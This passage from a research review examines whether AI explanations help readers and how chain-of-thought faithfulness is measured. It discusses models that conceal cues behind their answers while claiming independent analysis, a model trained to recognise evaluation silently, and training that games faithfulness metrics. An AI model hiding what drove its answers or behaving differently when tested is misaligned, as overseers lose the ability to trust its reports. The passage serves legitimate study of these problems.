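| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
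| One-sided argument | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| Arguments on both sides | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues also directly report how often readers accepted wrong answers, and those figures differ slightly: 54.2% with the answer alone, 54.0% with the full reasoning, 51.0% with the summary, 58.0% with the one-sided argument and 46.9% with both sides.

They conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. Seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by at most two, as an informative explanation should. People were exactly as accurate with the full reasoning as with the two-sided explanations. Even the one-sided explanations raised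 acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues' main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. They attribute the high figure to readers' limited knowledge of the subjects, but readers in all five groups had limited knowledge.

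The experiment was also too small to settle much. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true margin is wider, because each person judged several answers and some problems appeared in every group. The drop from 53% to 47% with two-sided arguments and the rise to 58% with one-sided ones could both easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with the full reasoning is only just outside the margin.

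Two-sided explanations are still worth testing in a bigger trial. DeepSeek V3 wrote them, with up to 250 words for each side. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. If such vague warnings only made readers more suspicious, readers should also have accepted fewer right answers, but they accepted slightly more.

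Whether the clinic should prefer arguments on both sides would depend on how often its model is wrong. If 90% of the answers were right and readers kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy would be 73% with the full reasoning and 66% with arguments on both sides. The clinic might still choose the two-sided version if acting on a wrong answer could do serious harm. But those arguments are about the problem, and a different model wrote them, so they don't explain why R1 answered as it did, even if they are the most useful text to show a doctor.

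### Larger experiments

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance. In it, 559 people solved ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI chatbot.

| What the chatbot showed | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
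|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Answer with a summary of the reasoning | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, then the answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both groups used GPT-5. The summaries made people trust the chatbot more but didn't improve their scores. The models were right on only half of these problems, so people could have followed more right answers and more wrong ones without changing the average score.

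The group in the third row used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see the model's answer, so the group's lower score could come from the length of the reasoning, the model or the button. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models may still write differently or make different kinds of mistake.

People in all three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, even though the researchers had promised a bonus to anyone who estimated their own score correctly.

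Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and most people also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles had a meaningful effect on how accurately people predicted. People followed GPT-4o's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect on how often people followed the prediction, and people who saw them took much longer to decide.

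Much of the extra reliance seemed to fall on wrong predictions, though Marusich and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis. The flat accuracy supports it only weakly. If people followed five more predictions in every hundred, and 70% of those were right, their accuracy would rise by just two points, which an experiment of this size might well miss.

An experiment on screening early-stage innovations supports the same conclusion. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 innovations to take forward. Lane and colleagues report that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. There were also signs that explanations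 led them to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how people use knowledge that an AI lacks. They had 752 participants act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants decided on each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

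| Reasoning shown | Final agreement with the AI, first 20 | Final agreement, next 20 | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

The reasoning made people agree with the AI more, and the effect was larger when they had important information that the AI lacked. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning led people to neglect their own knowledge. The agreement figures are good evidence for this, but the accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Reasoning had already made people modestly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, so a smaller gain from that higher starting point doesn't show that they ended up making worse decisions.

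Fernandes and colleagues favour having people work through a problem before they see the model's reasoning. This experiment also casts some doubt on that remedy, because every participant had committed to a decision first and the reasoning still pulled them towards the AI.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues looked for features of a response that would make people reject wrong answers in particular. They gave 308 people eight questions each, with answers that included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. To keep right and wrong answers comparable, they asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones.

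| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, a statistically significant difference. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

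People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Several wrote that having links made an answer more credible, which would be a poor reason to accept it. But the links generally led to accurate pages, so people who clicked could find out when the model was wrong. In comments, 45 people said they had gone against the model when it conflicted with its sources. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would presumably also make an answer seem more credible, but they wouldn't help readers catch its errors.

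Contradictions inside an explanation also helped readers reject wrong answers. In one explanation, ChatGPT said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. ChatGPT contradicted itself on only three questions, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. Readers also need to be able to spot the contradiction, and they may not in a long medical argument.

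### Seeing which sentence led to which

People who read a model's reasoning often assume that each thought leads to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this assumption in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy maths problems. To see whether one sentence affected a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else up to the later one, and had the model write the later one again. The model always chose the most probable token, so randomness couldn't cause a change. Another model then rated how similar the original and rewritten sentences were.

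Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question highlighted a sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences would have changed it if deleted. Only one would have. People also saw how the changed sentence began. They picked the right option 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or engineering.

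On half the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same option, so they weren't simply guessing, but that option was right only about 40% of the time. So if five doctors all read the model's reasoning and agree that the remark about age led to the recommendation, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

However, deleting a sentence isn't always a fair test of what a reader should understand. In one problem, James runs sprints of 60 metres, and the highlighted sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, which is a good answer to the question of where the 60 metres came from. But deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the length in the problem. The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting it made the model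 start with something else.

In another problem, deleting "Okay, let's see" from the start of the reasoning changed a later sentence from "Wait, is that right?" to one giving the total cost. It's hard to see how any reader could have predicted this, or why they would need to in order to understand how the model calculated the price.

Always choosing the most probable token creates another difficulty. If one sentence is only slightly more probable than another, a tiny shift in probability can reverse their order, and the test would count that as a complete change.

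The overall score also depends heavily on the choice of questions. People were right 37.8% of the time on R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Because readers tended to agree with one another, a different set of 50 questions could have moved the average by several points.

So the experiment shows that people can't tell, just by reading, which sentences shaped the next one, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand what determined the answer. To test that, the clinic could ask doctors which fact in a patient's record would change the recommendation if it were different, then change that fact and check whether the recommendation changes.

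### Where explanations help

The clearest successes came from material that looked different when the answer was wrong. For example, a source could contradict the model, or two numbers in an explanation could fail to match the conclusion. Readers have much less evidence to judge by when a model can argue fluently for either answer, and Kim and colleagues easily got ChatGPT to do this.

Explanations can also help just by making people agree more often with a model that is more accurate than they are. This seems to have happened with the first 20 candidates in the hiring experiment. The same increase in agreement becomes a problem when the reader has better information than the model.

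A faithful explanation might be more useful by helping readers see when their own information matters. Fernandes and colleagues cite work by Von Zahn and colleagues in which faithful information about a prediction model improved people's judgment of their own performance, particularly when it showed where the model's logic differed from theirs.

The clinic could check this with the invented patient, whose age affected the recommendation while his blood pressure had little effect. It would tell half the doctors that the model relied on his age and the other half that it relied on his blood pressure. Both reasons are medically sensible, so the two groups might accept the recommendation equally often. But if the clinic then asked about a 41-year-old with the same blood pressure, doctors in the second group would probably expect, wrongly, that the model would recommend the test.

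The test should include some wrong recommendations that a doctor could catch only by knowing the model's real reason. For example, the clinic could give the doctors a repeat reading that isn't in the model's record and shows that the patient's blood pressure is normal. Doctors who believe the model relied on blood pressure would probably reject its recommendation, even when it was right. Those who know it relied on age would see that the new reading probably wouldn't have changed the model's answer, and could decide whether age was enough reason to test the patient.

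## Checking that the tests measure faithfulness

Experiments with readers can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can improve people's decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random but sensible words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would find the right answers more convincing and make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

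Tests of faithfulness need checking too, but this is difficult because we rarely know the true explanation of a model's answer to compare the test results against. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, therefore treat all existing measures as proxies.

Human labels don't settle whether a test measures faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic scores with people's judgments of which reasoning was unfaithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people can only judge whether reasoning is plausible.

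### Three assumptions and their counterexamples

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use in 2020 relied on three assumptions, which they don't endorse. The counterexamples here are invented.

| Assumption | What researchers infer from it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | An explanation that gives different answers from the model is unfaithful, and one that reproduces them may be faithful | One model checks whether the patient is over 60, and another looks the age up in a memorized list. They always give the same answer |
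| On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | Similar cases with similar answers should have similar explanations | A model tests everyone over 60. Patients aged 60 and 61 get opposite answers from the same reasoning |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently | Deleting the important parts should change the answer | A model warns about two medicines that are dangerous only together. Deleting either one removes the warning, so each seems wholly responsible |

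In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that all three assumptions fail for language models. For example, removing a comma can change a model's answer, even though a person would call the two inputs nearly identical. Models may also keep classifying a review as positive or negative after someone deletes every word that expresses an opinion.

The tests can still be useful despite these failures. A researcher who suspects that two medicines interact can delete them separately and then together. But researchers need to understand a test's assumptions to know which extra checks to run.

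### Random variation between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to tests that run the model once on each input, because the same model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same input twice. The variation comes from the way a model draws its tokens. As *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) explains, the probability of token $i$ depends on its score $y_i$ and a setting called the temperature, $T$:

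$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

If "yes" has a score of 2 and "no" has a score of 1, the model writes "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0 it should in theory always write "yes".

The clinic's invented model recommended the test in 90% of runs on the original record, 88% with the blood pressure lowered, and 20% with the age changed to 41. If the clinic had run each version only once, it could by chance have seen the recommendation change when the blood pressure was lowered, or stay the same when the age was changed.

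| Comparison with one run of the original record | Chance that the answers differ, separate random draws | Chance that they differ, same random draws |
|---|---|---|
| The same record again | 18% | 0% |
| Blood pressure lowered | 20% | 2% |
| Age changed to 41 | 74% | 70% |

With separate draws, lowering the blood pressure would seem to change the recommendation for one patient in five, but nearly all of those changes would be noise. The clinic would also have a 26% chance of missing the effect of age.

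*Compared to What?* (2026) uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline, so that an edit counts as important only if it changes answers more often than rewording does. It also cites work that uses the same random draws in both runs, as in the last column. (The figures there assume that the answer is a single draw, and that the model says "yes" when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of saying so.)

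Researchers can also design the questions so that chance matters less. *CRoS* (2026) limits its cue test to questions that the model first answered correctly, and its cues suggest wrong answers. Because the questions are open-ended, a model that is guessing will seldom give the suggested answer.

### Causal diagnosticity

Researchers can work around the missing ground truth by giving a model a known reason for its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) do this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, using a method called causal diagnosticity.

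1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two edited versions of a model. One should believe that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no".
2. Write an explanation to match each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer". For the version that believes she is a researcher, the "researcher" explanation is faithful and the "lawyer" one isn't.
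3. Apply a faithfulness metric to both explanations, using that version of the model.
4. Repeat this for many questions, and count how often the faithful explanation gets the higher score.

If $Z$ is the set of pairs, and $F(u_i)$ and $F(v_i)$ are the scores of the faithful and unfaithful explanations in pair $i$, the diagnosticity of the metric is

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i \in Z} \mathbf{1}\left[F(u_i) > F(v_i)\right]$$

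The bracket equals 1 when the faithful explanation scores higher and 0 otherwise. In an invented example with ten pairs, the metric replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. That probability starts at 0.9 and there are two possible answers, so the answer changes if the probability falls by more than 0.4.

| Pair | Fall, faithful | Fall, unfaithful | Higher score | Answer changes, faithful | Answer changes, unfaithful |
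|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Faithful | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Faithful | No | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Faithful | No | No |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Unfaithful | No | No |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Faithful | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.12 | Faithful | No | No |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Unfaithful | No | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Faithful | No | No |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Unfaithful | No | Yes |
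| 10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Faithful | No | No |

The faithful explanation scores higher in seven of the ten pairs, so the diagnosticity is 0.7. If the metric recorded only whether the answer changed, the faithful explanation would score higher in pair 1, lower in pair 9 and the same in the other eight. Ties count as failures, so the diagnosticity would be 0.1.

Zaman and Srivastava compared seven metrics. Four use the changes to the written reasoning that Lanham and colleagues introduced. CC-SHAP estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. Simulatability here measures whether the explanation helps a small model predict the answer to the *same* question. The counterfactual-edit metric inserts a random word into the question and marks an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word.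 In the table, the first number in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second is for Gemma-2-9B, both small models from 2024.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Inserted error | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
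| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

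Zaman and Srivastava compare every metric with a baseline of 0.5 and conclude that all the metrics often fail to beat it. That conclusion is fair for the first six rows. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, but its advantage over chance was statistically significant in only five of eight cases.

The metrics in the last two rows produce many ties, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for them. A metric that randomly scored each explanation 1 or 0 with equal probability would get 0.25. Simulatability could hardly have done well in this experiment, because both explanations in a pair support the same answer. Its score is not evidence against tests that ask an observer to predict the model's answers to *other* questions.

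The method also depends on the edits having worked. In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, which can leave a model with only a shallow belief. They checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the other one. It nearly always was on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies. The extreme CC-SHAP scores on analogies may therefore have little to do with faithfulness. All the explanations there followed the same two templates, one about capitals and one about cities, so a metric that tended to score one template's wording higher could score close to 0 or 1.

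Some results were better with larger models. With a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, paraphrasing scored 0.94 on counting and 0.75 on fact checking, but only 0.40 on analogies. A test's results on small models therefore don't predict its results on large ones well, and the clinic would need to repeat the exercise on its own model.

### How the grader changes the score

In a cue test, a person or program must also decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared ways of making this decision on 10,276 cases from the twelve-model cue test described earlier.

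One method searched for phrases such as "professor suggests" and, if it found none, had three models vote on whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The other used the stricter Claude Sonnet 4 judge from that test. Overall, the rate at which Sonnet found acknowledgment was 12.9 percentage points lower, but the gap varied widely between cues.

| Cue | Phrase search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
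|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer taken without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| What the automated grader expected | 80.6% | 77.7% |

(Young also reports results for the phrase search alone, but they don't add up. The overall rate is 74.4%, while the rates for the five cues imply about 82%.)

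For the professor cue, 883 cases passed the first method and failed the second, while only two did the reverse. In a typical disputed case, the model mentions the professor but claims to have reached the same answer by its own analysis.

Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's is better for the clinic. The model had given a different answer without the cue, so the claim that it answered independently is probably false, and a doctor who believed it would underestimate the professor's influence. The phrase search is good enough for someone who only wants a warning that an outside opinion was present.

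The choice of grader also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the phrase search and vote, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. Young recommends using at least two graders and reporting the range. The study had no human labels to check the graders against, so the range shows how much they disagree but not which one is right.

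Faithfulness tests can disagree with each other as much as graders do. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two metrics to pick out a model's most faithful explanations, and the metrics often disagreed substantially. Zaman and Srivastava applied an unlearning test to reasoning that had failed the cue test. The unlearning test trains the model to forget the knowledge in one step of its reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. For one small Llama model, at least half of the reasoning they could test this way passed.

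### Models with a known hidden belief

Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden belief and then see whether their tools find it. The Taboo models described earlier are a simple case, but their secret word is the same in every conversation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wanted a belief that varies from prompt to prompt, namely the belief that someone is testing the model.

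They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to do this, but it also wrote at length about whether it was in a test, so they trained it further on reasoning with those passages removed. The final model rarely wrote that it suspected a test, and the § served as a label for answers in which it had recognized one without saying so.

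They then checked the label. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model printed the sign in 5.0% of its answers. This rose to 94.3% when the prompt said the model was being evaluated and fell to zero when the prompt said it wasn't. The sign also tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test item, but not on those where it had suspected that someone was probing its behaviour.

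Finally, Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from activations, using probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, all built on the original model. The score is how often a tool ranks a response with the sign above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each tool had a median score of 66.1% for probes, 71.7% for the Jacobian lens and 63.2% for the oracles. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results. In one of the four sets, prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign 97.3% of the time.

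Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable yet. That is true of the tools as they used them, but the sign may also be a poor label for whether the model believes it is being tested. The model printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam set, and on 98.3% even when the prompt said that the model was in real use. Donnelly and colleagues reply that a model in real use can still be under evaluation. The model may instead have learned to print the sign after anything in exam format unless the prompt told it not to. If so, a tool that correctly read the model's belief about testing would predict the sign poorly.

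Another of their results supports the idea that a direction can be used to influence a state but not to read it. Steering along one direction raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, or lowered it to 0.2%. Yet a probe that used the same direction, at the point where probes generally worked best, had a median score of 48.5%, no better than guessing.

### From test models to ordinary ones

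Success on a test model is weak evidence that a tool will work on an ordinary one. Training a model on thousands of documents about a single fact may store that fact unusually prominently, making it easier to read than a belief the model picked up during normal training. Donnelly and colleagues say their own setting is easy in several respects, since the cues are conspicuous and the sign is a kind of admission.

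A failure on the test model is more informative than a success, but it doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary models either. The tools were built on the original model and applied to a retrained copy, whose activations may have shifted. Someone studying an ordinary model could build the tools on that model. There is also only one test model so far, made with one training recipe.

The clinic could reduce the gap by making test models that resemble the case it cares about. It might train one copy of its model to recommend kidney tests because of age and another to recommend them because of blood pressure, then check that edits to the record affect each copy as intended. A faithfulness test that couldn't distinguish the two copies would be of no use for the real model. Success would be relevant evidence that the test works, though the real model may mix several reasons in a way that neither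 copy does.

### When developers train on the measure

A test can also lose its value after researchers have validated it. Suppose that half of a model's explanations are faithful, and that a test passes 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the unfaithful ones. An explanation that passes has a 75% chance of being faithful. Suppose a developer then trains the model to pass the test, and the only effect is that 85% of the unfaithful explanations pass instead of 30%. The pass rate rises from 60% to almost 88%, which looks like progress, but the chance that a passing explanation is faithful falls to 51%.

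Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had this kind of effect. Sutradhar and Roger warned of it when they trained on nearly the same thing they were measuring. Counterfactual simulation training would also be vulnerable to it if developers relied only on the simulator's score.

Sun and colleagues examined how far training on one test improves scores on others. They had three small models write several pieces of reasoning for each question, scored the reasoning with one test, and trained the models to favour high-scoring reasoning and, in some of the training, to avoid low-scoring reasoning. They did this separately for each of the four tests that change the written reasoning. Scores on the tests they hadn't trained on improved in 96 of 144 comparisons, compared with about 72 expected by chance.

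Training a model to do better on one test sometimes made it do worse on another. When the target was the inserted-error test, scores on the paraphrase test fell in 8 of 12 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of science questions, this training raised the inserted-error score from 0.097 to 0.191, while the score for cutting the reasoning short barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.119. Paraphrasing the reasoning ideally shouldn't shift the answer's probability at all, but the average shift grew from 0.022 to 0.038. The model may just have become more sensitive to any change in its reasoning, even though the inserted-error score alone would make its explanations look much more faithful.

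Training on the unlearning test carried over better, improving the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend it as a training target. However, they left out cue tests because the results depend heavily on how one identifies an acknowledgement. Most of the tests they included measure whether the model relies on its reasoning, so a model could do better on all of those and still never mention the specialist's letter that decided its answer.

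The natural precaution is to check a trained model with a different kind of test from the one used in training. *CRoS*, for example, trains a model with a reward based on scrambled reasoning, then checks the model with a cue test. This works only if developers don't also use the second test to choose between versions of the model, because repeated selection has much the same effect as training.

### The main tests compared

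The last column lists the error to look for first.

| Test | What it changes | What it assumes | Error it is prone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across questions | The wording or the decision | One belief lies behind all the answers | Mistaking some other consistent score, such as one based on age, for the belief |
| Truth probe | Nothing | The direction it finds stands for what the model takes to be true | Detecting something that only correlates with truth |
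| Verbalizer | Nothing | The description comes from the model's activations | Guessing from the text, or inventing details |
| Editing activations | The model's state during a run | The edit changes one belief and nothing else | Changing a plan or habit instead, or missing a second copy of the belief |
| Implanting a belief | The weights, through training | The model believes the claim and doesn't just repeat it | Teaching a habit along with the belief |
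| Editing the input | One fact in the question | Facts contribute separately | Missing a fact that another fact can replace, or counting random changes |
| Cue test | The prompt | The cue caused the switch, and the grader can recognize an acknowledgement | Counting a mention as an admission, or an omission as a falsehood |
| Changing the reasoning | The written steps | The model treats the altered text as its own | Missing a step that the model writes again, or measuring how readily it copies a stated answer |
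| Unlearning a step | The weights | Only the knowledge in that step disappears | Damaging other knowledge, especially in arithmetic, where the same symbols recur everywhere |
| Predicting other answers | The question put to the model | An explanation that helps prediction is true | Passing a false rule that happens to fit the usual cases |
| Causal diagnosticity | The model's reason, usually through the prompt | The edit took hold | Rewarding a preference for certain wording, or counting ties as failures |
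| Model with a known belief | The weights, through training | The label matches the belief, and ordinary models store beliefs in a similar way | Blaming the tool when the label is wrong, or trusting it because the belief was unusually easy to find |
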